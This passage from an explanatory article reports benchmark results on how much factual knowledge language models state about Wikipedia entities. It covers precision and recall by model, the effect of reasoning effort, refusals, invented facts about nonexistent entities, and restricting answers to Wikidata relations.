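| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

No model had a recall above 35%. GPT-5 Nano, one of the weakest models overall, had the highest precision because it made only about four statements per entity.

The best model may know more than the third of the facts it listed, because a model that omits a fact from a list may well give it when asked directly. With GPTKB, Hu and colleagues repeated the prompt about Vannevar Bush 100 times. GPT-4o mini listed about 21 facts in 52 runs and about 38 in 32 others. The weights were the same every time, so the shorter lists must have left out facts that the model could state.

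How much a model says can also depend on how much reasoning it uses. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities and had a recall of 17%. With more reasoning, it returned nothing for only 15, and its recall rose to 31%. Its precision fell from 85% to 77%, which suggests that the extra reasoning mainly lowered its threshold for stating facts. More reasoning made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning helped Gemini and GPT models considerably in WikiProfile, but that comparison was with no reasoning at all. The tasks also differ, because a question specifies which fact to look for, unlike an open prompt.

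Refusals also matter, since GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, twice as many as for any other type of entity. Models that are more willing to answer may also make up facts. Giordano and Razniewski included 100 entities that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 stated facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

### Results by number of Wikidata statements

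BeQu takes its entities from Wikipedia but uses Wikidata to filter them. An entity needs at least 10 Wikidata statements and an article of at least 2,000 characters. A language model also rates how informative, unambiguous and suitable for a test each entity is, and any low rating excludes the entity. These filters remove the most obscure entities, including everything in Kumar and colleagues' "fine-tail" group, which contains items with fewer than three statements.

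For the comparison by popularity mentioned with PopQA, Giordano and Razniewski divided the remaining entities into three groups by number of statements and sampled 200 from each. About 62% of the remaining entities have 10 to 19 statements, 33% have 20 to 49, and 5% have 50 or more.

| | 10–19 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
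| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4's recall was much lower for less popular entities, but its precision hardly changed. An open prompt lets a model leave out facts it is unsure of, whereas a fixed question turns the same uncertainty into a wrong answer or a refusal. Precision on an open prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would be right about a given fact. The lower recall for less popular entities may also be partly due to the reference facts, because a web search for an obscure name probably returns more pages about something else.

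### Imposing Wikidata's relations

Giordano and Razniewski also tested models that had to use Wikidata's relations. The prompt included GPT-5.4's list of common Wikidata properties. The models did not reason in this experiment, so its scores are not directly comparable with those above. For example, GPT-5.4's precision with the open prompt was 84% in the results above and 71% in this experiment. Recall for this experiment is calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

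| Model | Prompt | Triples per entity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Open | 25.0 | 71% | 25% |
| | Wikidata list | 6.9 | 83% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 38.5 | 57% | 26% |
| | Wikidata list | 9.7 | 72% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 6.3 | 52% | 6% |
| | Wikidata list | 8.6 | 59% | 8% |

The list raised precision for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 but reduced their recall by half or more. It slightly improved both measures for Llama 4 Scout, which produces little without it.

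The loss of recall supports the argument about availability bias. When GPT-5.4 had to keep to a list of common relations, it missed roughly half of the reference facts it had covered without the list, and a test limited to such relations could not have measured them. But GPT-5.4 used only 64 relations with the list, compared with more than 3,300 without it. Wikidata has thousands of relations, so the experiment shows the effect of a short list more than the limits of Wikidata.

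BeQu doesn't remove the bias entirely, because its scores depend on which entities pass the filters and which facts appear in the first 20 web documents. In a check on 100 entities, those 20 documents held only 41% of the information found in 200 documents. An open prompt helps researchers discover subjects that test designers overlooked, but to find out whether a model knows one particular fact, such as who designed the Conner House, they still have to ask for it, preferably in several ways.
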